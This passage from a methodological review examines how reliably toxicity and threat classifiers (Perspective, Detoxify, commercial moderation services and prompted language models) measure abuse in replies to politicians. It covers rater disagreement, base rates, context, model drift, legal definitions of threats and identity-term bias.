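Precision, recall and F1 are calculated as if the reference labels were correct, so raters' mistakes and disagreements affect the classifier's scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are toxic and a classifier flags exactly those 100. The human raters miss 20 of them and wrongly call 45 of the 900 harmless replies toxic, an error rate of 5%. Their labels then list 125 toxic replies, 25% more than there really are, and the classifier has flagged 80 of these. Measured against those labels, the classifier would have a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.71, even though it made no mistakes.

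Raters' errors can also raise a classifier's score. In this example, a classifier that reproduced every rater mistake would get a perfect F1 and be wrong about 65 replies. This is a risk for Perspective and Detoxify, because crowd workers labeled their training data and often label their test data too. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such agreement shows only that Perspective follows Jigsaw's rating scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

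Having more raters per reply averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a standard that the raters share and other people would reject. ParityBOT's three reviewers were all white and had similar backgrounds, which makes their disagreement more striking. Three other reviewers might have confirmed 40% or 70% of the flags.

The best available standard for judging a classifier is how well people agree with each other on the same texts. If two careful readers reach a kappa of about 0.7 and the classifier agrees with them equally well, only better labels could show that it has room to improve. If the readers reach only 0.22, it is hard to distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one using their labels, and a precision of 52% is a rough indication at most.

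### Politicians' posts and random tweets

In a 2025 article, *Incivility or Invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores with human coding of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier gets that score if a third of its flags are right and it finds a third of the uncivil tweets, or if all its flags are right and it finds a fifth of them. Perspective may do better on replies, because political incivility is a different concept from toxicity and members of Congress presumably swear less than people who reply to them. The result is still strong evidence against using the toxicity score to measure incivility, as many studies do.

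In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech detection on randomly sampled tweets rather than preselected ones. From the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022, they drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but only 0.7% were hateful on average, so raw agreement could have passed 90% even if the annotators had never agreed on a single hateful tweet. More reassuringly, the annotators had to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 on practice tweets before they started.

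This test measured average precision, which combines the precision at every threshold into one number. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would score roughly the prevalence of hate speech, here 0.7%. Across languages, countries and models, the mean score was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the datasets that academics normally use for testing, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. In English, Perspective's identity attack score got 10.1%, 58.9% and 95.1% on the same three sets. Perspective still did better than the open hate speech models in every language except German.

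Much of this fall occurs because academic datasets contain far more hate speech than Twitter does. But the same problem affects studies of real replies. Replies to politicians probably contain more hate speech than random tweets, so a classifier should score above 9.4% on them but below its published benchmark results.

Tonneau and colleagues also examined the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful. On average, 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. Other misrated tweets quoted or reported hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. A substantial share of the neutral tweets with high scores, usually replies, might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the tweets being answered.

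Results for commercial moderation services depend heavily on the choice of test set. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on comments from four public datasets. (Google's was its paid cloud service, not Perspective.) One test used 50,000 of Jigsaw's labelled comments, half of them toxic. The last column of the table uses the same error rates to calculate what the precision would be if 10% of replies were toxic.

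| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Precision, half toxic | Precision, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92% | 58% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 81% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 63% | 16% |

Amazon's figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the auditors suspect that Amazon trained its service on these comments. On HateXplain, another human-labelled dataset, Amazon flagged 46% of the harmless texts, and the other three services flagged 45% to 78%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences that mostly express hate indirectly, the services missed 36% to 64% of the toxic sentences. The providers may have changed their models since 2024. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* notes that *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a larger audit by the same researchers and others, also found that implicit hate speech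 went undetected.

### Large language models as raters

Researchers who replace Perspective mostly turn to prompted language models. Two 2026 comparisons favour these models, if researchers pick the right one. Both used posts that open a discussion, so neither is a direct test on replies.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied communities around otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women) and some general gaming communities. Two people with more than six years' experience of the games labelled 4,308 randomly chosen posts from Reddit and from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They reached a Cohen's kappa (the two-rater version of the measure) of 0.84. The team chose the Perspective thresholds that maximized its F1 on these posts, which were 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit, far below the customary 0.7.

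| Detector | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Weibo F1 | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
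| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

GPT-4o mini found 78% of the toxic Reddit posts, while the larger GPT-4o found only 10% with the same kind of prompt. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the models themselves. Accuracy alone would have hidden GPT-4o's failure, since it classified 97% of the Reddit posts correctly. COLD, a classifier for Chinese, classified 95% of them correctly without finding a single toxic one.

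All these figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose both the prompt and Perspective's thresholds on the same posts it used for the test. The annotators also followed a rule that Perspective wasn't designed for. In complaints about a game or its story, they did not count swearing or strong dissatisfaction as toxic unless the post also insulted, threatened or harassed somebody. A researcher can write such a rule into a language model's prompt, but Perspective accepts only the text. This is a real advantage of language models, but it means the gap in F1 is partly due to only the language models being given the rule.

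*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did include the raters' definition and boundary rules in the prompt. Three researchers labelled 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI and found 14.6% of them toxic. Eight language models given this prompt had F1 scores from 0.50 to 0.76. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.79. Its kappa against the final labels was 0.72, while the researchers' own kappa, before they discussed their differences, was 0.69 on the more heated half of the sample. By that measure, these labels could show little further improvement.

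Among the other models in the test, GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were wrong. GLM-4-32B found only 38%, and 73% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that GLM-4-32B flagged about 8% of the posts, GPT-5.4-mini about 16% and GPT-5-mini about 29%. Published toxicity rates based on the same prompt and the same posts could therefore differ by a factor of more than three, depending on the model used.

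The direction of the errors is also hard to predict. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used the open model Ministral to label conversations between software developers. Two researchers reviewed 1,874 conversations that the process had flagged for checking and changed 169 labels. The model had labeled 155 of these conversations harmless when they were toxic, and 14 toxic when they were harmless.

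In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that Claude models err the other way on news comments, flagging more of them as toxic than crowd raters did. This test bears most directly on replies because most of its 1.25 million comments, taken from Civil Comments, answer another comment. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same four-level question as the raters. On a 5% sample, the raters called 7.5% of comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%. Haiku caught 65% of the comments that the raters called toxic and flagged 19% of the others, compared with 75% and 23% for Sonnet. At those rates, the raters agreed with only about one in five of either model's flags.

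Yue and Vance traced many of the extra flags to the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowd rater, compared with the majority of the others, the rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". To test whether the word itself was responsible, the team rewrote all 24,116 second-person comments in the sample in the third person and had the models label them again. Across the whole sample, Haiku's flag rate on harmless comments fell from 18.8% to 15.8% and Sonnet's from 23.2% to 19.2%. Replacing "they" with "you" in harmless comments deep in a thread raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

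Yue and Vance argue against the possibility that the models notice real hostility that the raters overlooked. Among comments that no rater called toxic, Haiku flagged 8% of those with no "you" and 43% of those with four or more. But some of these comments do seem hostile. One of the paper's own examples is "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Most people would take this as an insult, and Jigsaw's definition gives some reason to judge it more harshly when it addresses somebody in the discussion than when it is about an absent third person. The comment recommending an awesome article, however, does not seem hostile. The models seem to be right about some of the disputed comments and wrong about many, and only fresh human reading could show the proportion.

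People replying to a politician usually call her "you", while people mentioning her in passing are more likely to write "she". A language model with this bias would therefore rate replies as more toxic than mentions even if people were equally rude in both. It could also give higher toxicity ratings to the replies under the posts of a politician who argues with her critics, because both sides say "you" in the long exchanges that result. Yue and Vance tested only English text and, among commercial models, only Claude, though five open models showed the same tendency.

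### Reading a reply with the post it answers

The crowd raters who labeled Civil Comments saw each comment by itself. Xenos and other researchers later showed new raters 9,903 of the replies, each with the comment it answered. According to Yue and Vance, the new raters called 1.2% of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. If the new raters are right, about five in six of the original toxic labels were wrong, and a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would be wrong about the same share of the replies it called toxic.

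*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found the opposite. Raters judged more comments toxic once they could see the context. The two results are compatible because the post above a reply can make the reply look more or less toxic. The replies in this table are invented.

| Reply | The post it answers | Read alone | Read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a vile thing to say. Crawl back under your rock." | A man tells a woman MP that she belongs at home | Abuse | A defence of the MP |
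| "Sure, women are far too delicate to read a budget." | A columnist doubts that a woman can run the finance ministry | Sexism | Sarcasm about sexism |
| "Enjoy the peace and quiet!" | An MP says she is leaving politics because of threats | Good wishes | Gloating |
| "Shame he only broke the window." | A report of an attack on an MP's office | Unclear | Approval of violence |

Counter-speech (replies that oppose abuse) often uses the vocabulary of abuse, so raters who can see the thread will label less of it toxic. Seeing the thread can add or remove toxic labels on sarcasm. Raters label polite malice and jokes about an event toxic only when they can see the event. Whether context raises or lowers the total number of toxic labels therefore depends on the mix of replies. Where commenters are trading insults, context probably removes more labels than it adds, since a rude answer to a rude comment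 looks like part of a quarrel. Under the posts of a woman who has just reported a threat, context might well add more labels than it removes.

Totals can also hide changes in individual labels. Suppose context changes 30 of 1,000 replies from toxic to harmless and another 30 from harmless to toxic. A researcher who looked only at the share of toxic replies would see no change and conclude that context doesn't matter, although 60 labels have changed. If the 30 replies newly labeled toxic are sexist remarks and the 30 no longer labeled toxic are supporters swearing at trolls, the new labels also support a quite different conclusion about what the politician receives.

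Part of the gap between the two results may come from the raters rather than the threads. The second group of raters for Civil Comments were different people working at a different time, and the earlier sections showed how much raters vary. The choice of threads also matters. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of threads in six languages, used a language model to pick threads that already seemed to contain toxicity, and asked annotators whether a comment *might* count as toxic. Both choices should bring in more borderline cases than a random sample would. Its annotators could see the thread, but their agreement was still moderate at best, with scores between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper suggests that they often agreed that a thread was toxic but disagreed about which comment was to blame. If so, seeing the thread doesn't settle who started a fight, which a study of replies to one person needs to determine.

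Showing a language model the thread doesn't reliably help it score replies. Yue and Vance measured how the share of toxic comments changes with each further level of reply. Among the 9,903 replies whose raters saw the parent comment, the share that raters labeled toxic fell by 0.13 percentage points per level, while the share that Haiku labeled toxic, also with the parent comment, rose by 1.92 points. Across all replies in the corpus, the model's error in this trend was larger with the parent comment than without it. On replies where either the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting "you" in both comments removed only a quarter of the error, so something else in the exchange also affected Haiku's labels, possibly the disagreement itself.

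Counter-speech also distorts counts of abusive replies to politicians. A study that treats every toxic reply as an attack on the politician will report more abuse when people defend her more vigorously. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2024 work in which language systems labelled counter-speech as hateful because they could not distinguish using a slur from quoting one.

### The same text, scored later

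Perspective's score for the same text can also change over time, because Jigsaw retrains the model. When Pozzobon and others rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentence openings in 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen by 49%. They also found that the new scores changed the toxicity ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, because slurs and coded insults change and a frozen model would miss the new ones, but the lack of a record of the updates caused harm. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw announced updates only in a discussion group and said it could not cover all of them there. The 49% change was measured on sentence openings, not replies, so it doesn't show how much the results of a study of politicians would have changed. A change of that size would, however, be larger than most differences between elections.

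*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) may show the effect in political data. Its main measure showed incivility rising in tweets by members of parliament from 2017 to 2022. Average Perspective toxicity showed no such rise, but it showed similar differences between populist and other parties, and between parties in and out of government. The paper attributes the missing trend to Perspective's known limitations over time and across languages. The two instruments may instead measure different things, but this is less likely because the party differences were similar, as one would expect if Perspective's standard had shifted in the same way for all parties.

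Comparing women and men in the same week is therefore safer than comparing different years, but it is safe only if the two groups' replies have the same spread of dates. Suppose an early version of a classifier flags 10% of replies and a later version flags 5% of equally hostile ones. If women received 3,000 replies in the early period and 7,000 in the later one, and men received 7,000 and then 3,000, the update alone would result in 6.5% of the replies to women being flagged and 8.5% of the replies to men.

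Researchers can avoid this drift by scoring all the replies at once at the end, and by rescoring a fixed set of test replies whenever they have to spread the work out. They can do this with Perspective only until it closes. An open model such as Detoxify gives the same scores for as long as somebody keeps the file. Commercial language models fall in between. When Yue and Vance sent the same comments to Claude Haiku in a later batch, 2.4% of the flags changed. That is small next to the drift in Perspective, but it is about a third of the share of comments that the crowd called toxic.

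## Can the classifiers recognise threats?

Most of the tests described so far measured toxicity, hate speech or incivility as a whole. Threats make up a small part of each, so a classifier can do well overall and badly on threats. Any figure for threats also depends on how the study defines a threat, and these definitions differ considerably.

### What counts as a threat

Perspective's threat attribute covers text that expresses "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence". The table applies that definition to invented examples of six kinds of menacing reply.

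| Kind | Example | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "I'm going to slap you when you come to Leeds." | Yes |
| Conditional threat | "Vote for this and I'll break your nose." | Yes, because the writer still states an intention |
| Wish for harm | "I hope you fall down the stairs." | No, because the writer doesn't propose to do anything |
| Incitement | "Somebody ought to give her a slap." | Unclear, because the writer leaves the violence to others |
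| Veiled threat | "Lovely house. Shame about the locks." | Only if the reader infers an intention |
| Rape threat | "I'm coming round tonight, and I won't take no for an answer." | Yes, if the reader recognises it as violence, though the definition doesn't mention sex |

Raters don't apply such distinctions consistently. Kumar and colleagues asked their participants to choose categories for the comments they found toxic. The typical group of five had a kappa of only 0.10 on the categories, and when all five called a comment toxic, they chose identical categories just 0.4% of the time. Some participants chose "threat" for a comment telling members of the "Deep State" to jump off the Brooklyn Bridge, although its writer did not threaten to harm them. The odds of choosing "threat" were 1.16 times as high for men as for women, and 1.87 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. Jigsaw's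 raters had different instructions, but if they interpreted "threat" as loosely, Perspective's threat score will respond to wishes and insults that its definition excludes. That may be part of the reason the Samara Centre's bot labelled so many tweets to Canadian candidates as threats.

Researchers who build their own measures say openly what they count. *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026), a study of 26 US officials for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, defined "violent rhetoric" as explicit and veiled threats and language that dehumanises officials or wishes them dead, such as a tweet hoping that Joe Biden dies. It left out calls to imprison an official and ambiguous phrases such as "get rid of", which could refer to an election.

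*Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the World Health Organization's definition of violence. It counts "I am going to kill you" as violence even from someone on the other side of the world, because the words can do psychological harm. It does not count a private user's demand that the United States invade Canada and kill everyone, because that user does not command an army.

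*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) has a narrower class, "violent hate", which combines direct threats with calls for physical harm or extermination. The class includes only tweets that are hate speech against a protected group, so a threat to break a minister's legs over a fuel tax would not count.

Some published totals include nonviolent speech. Security Management's *Hate Amplified* reports that the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, a campaign group, found a 327% increase in violent threats and impeachment calls against US judges. Impeachment is lawful, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from threats.

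### What a court would ask

A criminal case needs evidence that scoring a reply's text cannot provide. In American law, a "true threat" is a statement that conveys a serious intention to commit unlawful violence, as opposed to a joke or an exaggeration. The US Supreme Court held in Counterman v. Colorado (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Prosecutors need not show that the speaker planned to carry out the threat.

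Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and he opened new accounts when she blocked him. One message said that staying in "cyber life" was going to kill her. Another asked whether it was her in a white Jeep. A classifier would presumably score the second message close to zero, which would be right for those words alone. The menace came from the number of messages, the new accounts and the hint that he was watching her. The Supreme Court set aside his conviction because Colorado's courts had asked only how a reasonable person would take the messages, not what he understood about them.

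The opposite problem arose in Watts v. United States (1969). At a rally, a young man said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court called this political hyperbole, citing its conditional wording, the setting and the audience's laughter. Any good threat classifier ought to flag the sentence, even though saying it was not a crime.

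A threat score estimates how likely a reader is to see an intention to harm in the text. It gives some indication of how others would take the words, but none of what the writer understood. Most people who make threats never act on them, and the score doesn't show whether a particular threat is credible. That depends on whether the writer knows where the target lives, owns a weapon or has approached her before.

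The wording of a threat may even mislead. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) studied 14 real threat texts and found heightened hostility in those whose writers did not go on to commit violence. The writers who did showed more awareness of reality as other people see it. Fourteen texts can't establish a rule, but if the pattern held more widely, the severe toxicity score, which is meant to rise with hatred and aggression, would tend to give the less dangerous writers higher scores.

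Violent posts far outnumber criminal cases. Doctor and colleagues estimate that the platforms they studied carried at least 170,000 violent posts about 26 officials between October 2021 and September 2025. CBS News searched the records of all 94 federal court districts and found 126 federal prosecutions in 2025 for threats against federal and top state officials, according to a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Prosecutors can't trace every account or pursue every case, and state courts handle some cases. But many of the 170,000 posts were presumably death wishes or dehumanising insults that would not meet the legal test for a threat, so researchers should not describe flagged posts as criminal threats.

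### Few examples to learn from

Threats are rare even in data that developers have enriched with abuse. The training file for Jigsaw's first public competition contains 159,571 Wikipedia comments, of which 7,877 are labelled as insults, 1,595 as severely toxic and 478 as threats. Threats therefore make up 0.3% of the comments, or about one for every 16 insults. Unitary fine-tuned Detoxify's "original" model on this data. The copy of Civil Comments distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 1,804,874 training comments. If threats were equally rare there, it would contain about 5,400 of them.

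Jigsaw acknowledged a related weakness in an older description of Perspective's attributes, reproduced in the documentation for the *perspective* package, which connects the statistics language R to Perspective. The description lists threat, insult and identity attack as experimental, and warns that Jigsaw had trained them on less data than the main toxicity models and tested them less thoroughly. Later tests added little evidence about threats. The main test of the newer model by Lees and colleagues used 1.3 million records that annotators had labelled only for toxicity, so the model's high AUC for English does not show how well it recognises threats. Jigsaw's first competition did include threats, but it ranked entries by their average AUC across six labels. The best entries averaged about 0.99, which could conceal a weaker result on any one label.

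*Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (Zhang, Amsler and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of violent language with ordinary rudeness. Two coders labelled 900 posts for each of four kinds of incivility. In the first sample, about 27% of posts (roughly 240) were impolite, and 1.5% (roughly 14) threatened physical harm or promoted political violence. The team then searched for more positive examples, partly with Perspective, and trained a classifier for each kind. The F1 was 0.93 for impoliteness and 0.65 for violent rhetoric.

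The second figure would probably be lower on ordinary tweets, because the team tested the classifiers on data it had enriched with violent posts. Rarity may not be the only cause. The team's example of violent rhetoric is a slogan about the Northeast fighting "against the left", and it is hard to see how a model could learn to tell this from ordinary campaigning. Violent rhetoric peaked around the attack on Brazil's Congress in January 2023. Many of the uncivil posts came from left-wing users who seemed to be condemning the other side's behaviour, so counting uncivil posts does not measure threats.

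### How many threats do general classifiers miss?

Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments that participants had rated furthest above Perspective's score. Two coders classified 39 as identity attacks and 9 as threats of violence or rape. These results show that Perspective badly underrated some threats, but not what share of all threats it underrated, because nobody counted the threats it scored correctly. A comment could also enter this group with a middling score, as one did at 0.48.

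A small direct test gave a more favourable result. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, worked with civil society groups to collect gender-based abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Perspective missed two of the 17 French threats of physical violence (12%), compared with 47% of the items that expressed animosity, which is often covert. The test measured only whether Perspective flagged an item as abuse, not whether it recognised a threat. Perspective also flagged 60% of the harmless French items that concerned women or gender, so it caught most of the threats partly because it flagged so many items.

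The team's own French model, fine-tuned on the new data, was better than Perspective overall but missed six of the 17 threats, four more than Perspective. Four comments are too few to rank the two models on threats, but the result does show that a model can improve on average while getting worse in the rarest and most serious category.

### Classifiers built to find violence

The YouTube THREAT corpus was the first public dataset made for threat detection. According to Chen and colleagues, it contains 28,643 sentences from comments on 19 videos about divisive religious and political topics, and its annotators marked 1,387 (4.8%) as violent threats or expressions of sympathy with violence. That share is unusually high because of the choice of videos. An early support vector machine classifier reached an F1 of 0.69 on single sentences.

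In Chen and colleagues' own dataset of 30,000 posts, the share of violent posts varied widely by source. It was 1.56% on Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right, and 0.73% on a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. It was 0.12% on the political forums of Reddit, which bans violent content. In total, at least two of the three coders judged 243 posts violent.

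The coders' kappa was 0.48, and they disagreed on 676 posts, nearly three times as many as they finally classified as violent. The kappa and the number of disagreements together imply that each coder independently marked about 440 posts as violent on average. A study with one coder per post could have reported almost twice as much violence in the same data. The coders disagreed about hypothetical scenarios, metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate, jokes, and how likely a threat was to lead to harm.

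Chen and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats a post as a collection of separate words. Tested on equal numbers of violent and non-violent posts, it correctly classified 73.6% of the posts in their own dataset and 82.2% of the YouTube sentences. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it got 68% to 72% right, which suggests that violent language has much in common across platforms. It often missed euphemisms, coded language, allusions to guillotines and threats inside long, otherwise peaceful posts. A method that ignores word order could be expected to miss these, and newer language models may well do better.

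Doctor and colleagues used two such models in sequence. They searched X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and web forums for posts with an official's name near a violent keyword, and randomly sampled 800,000 of the roughly 16 million results. GPT-4o mini removed the irrelevant posts, and the larger GPT-4o applied the full definition to the rest, which about 12,500 posts met. On 700 hand-coded posts, the system had an F1 of 0.80, with two false alarms and two misses.

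Those numbers are consistent with only eight correct detections, since 2 × 8 ÷ (2 × 8 + 2 + 2) = 0.80. Precision and recall were therefore both 8 out of 10, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for each runs from about 44% to 97%. False alarms were rare, at 2 in 690 posts (0.3%), but there were too few cases to tell whether the system found most of the violent posts or missed half of them. Posts without a violent keyword never reached the system.

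Some violent posts in the same study mentioned one person but attacked another. For one public figure, 85% of the violent posts that mentioned the figure's X account targeted somebody else, such as a judge whom the figure had criticised. Doctor and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o again to identify who each post threatened (F1 of 0.81 on 500 posts), which left about 8,500 of the 12,500 posts. A study that assumed every threatening reply targeted the account it answered would have counted nearly seven times as many threats against that figure as there were.

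### Why most threat alerts are false

Suppose a study has 100,000 replies, of which 100 are threats. Its classifier has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would be very good by the standards above. It finds 70 of the threats but also flags about 500 of the 99,900 other replies. Precision is 70 ÷ 570, or 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts are false.

Precision is this low because threats are so rare. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the number of threats.

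| Threats in 100,000 replies | Threats found | False alarms | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 507 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 70 | 500 | 570 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 495 | 1,195 | 59% |

The number of flags depends mostly on how many replies a politician gets, so it barely reflects changes in real threats. If two politicians get the same number of harmless replies, but one receives 10 threats and the other 100, their flag counts differ by only 12%. Doubling the harmless replies would add about 500 flags, even with no new threats.

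Researchers can subtract the expected false alarms, but they need to know the false-positive rate very accurately. If they assume 0.5% and the true rate is 0.4%, they subtract 100 flags too many, which is more than the 70 genuine detections. To estimate a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 19,000 harmless replies by hand.

Balanced tests hide this, as they did for the commercial moderation services. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right on 73.6% of a set that was half violent. If its error rate were the same on violent and harmless posts, then on all 30,000 posts it would find about 179 of the 243 violent ones and raise about 7,900 false alarms, for a precision of 2%. Doctor and colleagues' system has much lower error rates, but its precision would still be only 22% if one reply in 1,000 were a threat. Its false-positive rate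 might be lower on ordinary replies, most of which contain no violent keyword and are easier to dismiss.

The same 12% is a good result for triage, where people read whatever the classifier flags. Reviewers read 570 replies instead of 100,000, which at half a minute each takes under five hours instead of more than 800, and one alert in eight is a real threat. Lowering the threshold would catch more threats but give reviewers more to read. A security team may accept this because a missed threat can do far more harm than half a minute spent on a false alarm.

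Human review removes false alarms, but it can't recover the 30 threats that the classifier never flagged, so a reviewed total is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The missed threats are also unlikely to be a random sample, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that euphemistic and coded threats would be over-represented. A coded threat such as "Lovely house. Shame about the locks" may frighten its target more than a crude threat from a stranger abroad. To estimate how many threats it misses, a team would also have to read a random sample of unflagged replies. At the rates in this example, it would have to read more than 3,000 of them, on average, to find one threat.

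### Threats of sexual violence

A single threat category can combine very different experiences. The Technical University of Munich surveyed 1,114 politically active people in Germany in 2024, two thirds of them politicians, for HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* ("Attacked and left alone"). HateAid is a human rights organisation that supports targets of online abuse. Almost a quarter of the women reported threats of sexual violence such as rape, compared with 3% of the men. Men more often reported other threats of physical violence, such as beating or murder (51%, against 43% of women). These percentages probably cover only respondents who had experienced online abuse, because only 53% of all the men had. The sample is not representative, but an eightfold difference is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

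Women were more likely than men to receive sexual threats, and men were more likely to receive other kinds, so the survey's summary does not show which group was more likely to receive a threat of any kind. The share of women who received some threat could be anywhere from 43%, if every woman who received a sexual threat also received another kind, to about 67%, if no woman received both. For men, the range is 51% to 54%. A study that reported only the total might find little difference between women and men and miss the eightfold difference in sexual threats.

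Perspective returns one threat score and does not separate rape threats from others. Its sexually explicit attribute doesn't solve this, because it responds to sexual content whether or not there is a threat. A rape threat may also contain no words that a classifier would recognise as sexual, and many sexual threats leave the writer's intention unstated. One local politician told the German researchers that commenters had threatened her with rape or had written, in cruder terms, that all she needed was a good seeing-to. The second kind of remark states no intention to act, so it falls outside Perspective's definition of a threat, although she mentioned it alongside the rape threats.

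Surveys count people while classifiers count replies, so a woman who received one rape threat and a woman who received 200 look the same in a survey, but the second would dominate a count of replies. Surveys also rely on memory and on each person's idea of what a threat is, but they can cover private messages and deleted comments that researchers never collect.

Classifiers have barely been tested on whether they recognise sexual threats as well as other threats, because the datasets contain so few sexual threats. Chen and colleagues found 13 sexually violent posts in 30,000, and 11 of those came from the incel forum. ALTO's annotators agreed that 11 of 3,022 items in three languages threatened or incited sexual violence, even though the team had searched for gendered abuse. With 11 examples, each miss lowers measured recall by about nine percentage points.

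## Do the classifiers over-flag some groups?

The error rates given so far are averages over many kinds of text. A classifier with an acceptable average error rate can still flag harmless replies far more often when they name a certain group or use a certain dialect or language. This can distort comparisons between politicians, because they receive different kinds of replies. An MP who campaigns for gay rights will get more replies containing the word "gay", and if that word alone raises the score, she will seem to get more abuse than she does.

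### How a group's name comes to signal toxicity

Journalists and users found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to text about women and minority groups. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports on this as *Incident 13*, dates the problem to 27 February 2017, the month the service went public. Jigsaw saw the same fault in its own early models, which gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless.

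Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the fault to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as a test set from the same collection (9.6%), about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The table repeats the calculation for other words. Its last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

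| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

During training, each comment pulls the model's score towards its own label. If a model's only input were whether a comment contained "gay", it would score comments containing the word at 0.58, where the upward and downward pulls balance. A real model also uses the other words, but "I", "am", "a" and "man" are common in both toxic and harmless comments, so "gay" largely determines the score of "I am a gay man".

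As with Detoxify and "stupid", the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn that it can be a plain description. Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *SS-BERT* (2021) cites research in which a classifier built on BERT gave too much weight to group names and too little to the surrounding words, which led to false positives.

Newer research data can have the same imbalance. Auditors found that 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain dataset containing a neutral word for a minority group were labelled as hate speech. A model fine-tuned on such data could learn an even stronger association between a group's name and hate speech than Jigsaw's early model did.

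### What rebalancing did

Jigsaw's remedy was to add harmless examples. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share of examples containing each word into line with the rest of the data. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. To test whether any extra data would have helped, they gave a control model 4,620 random passages instead.

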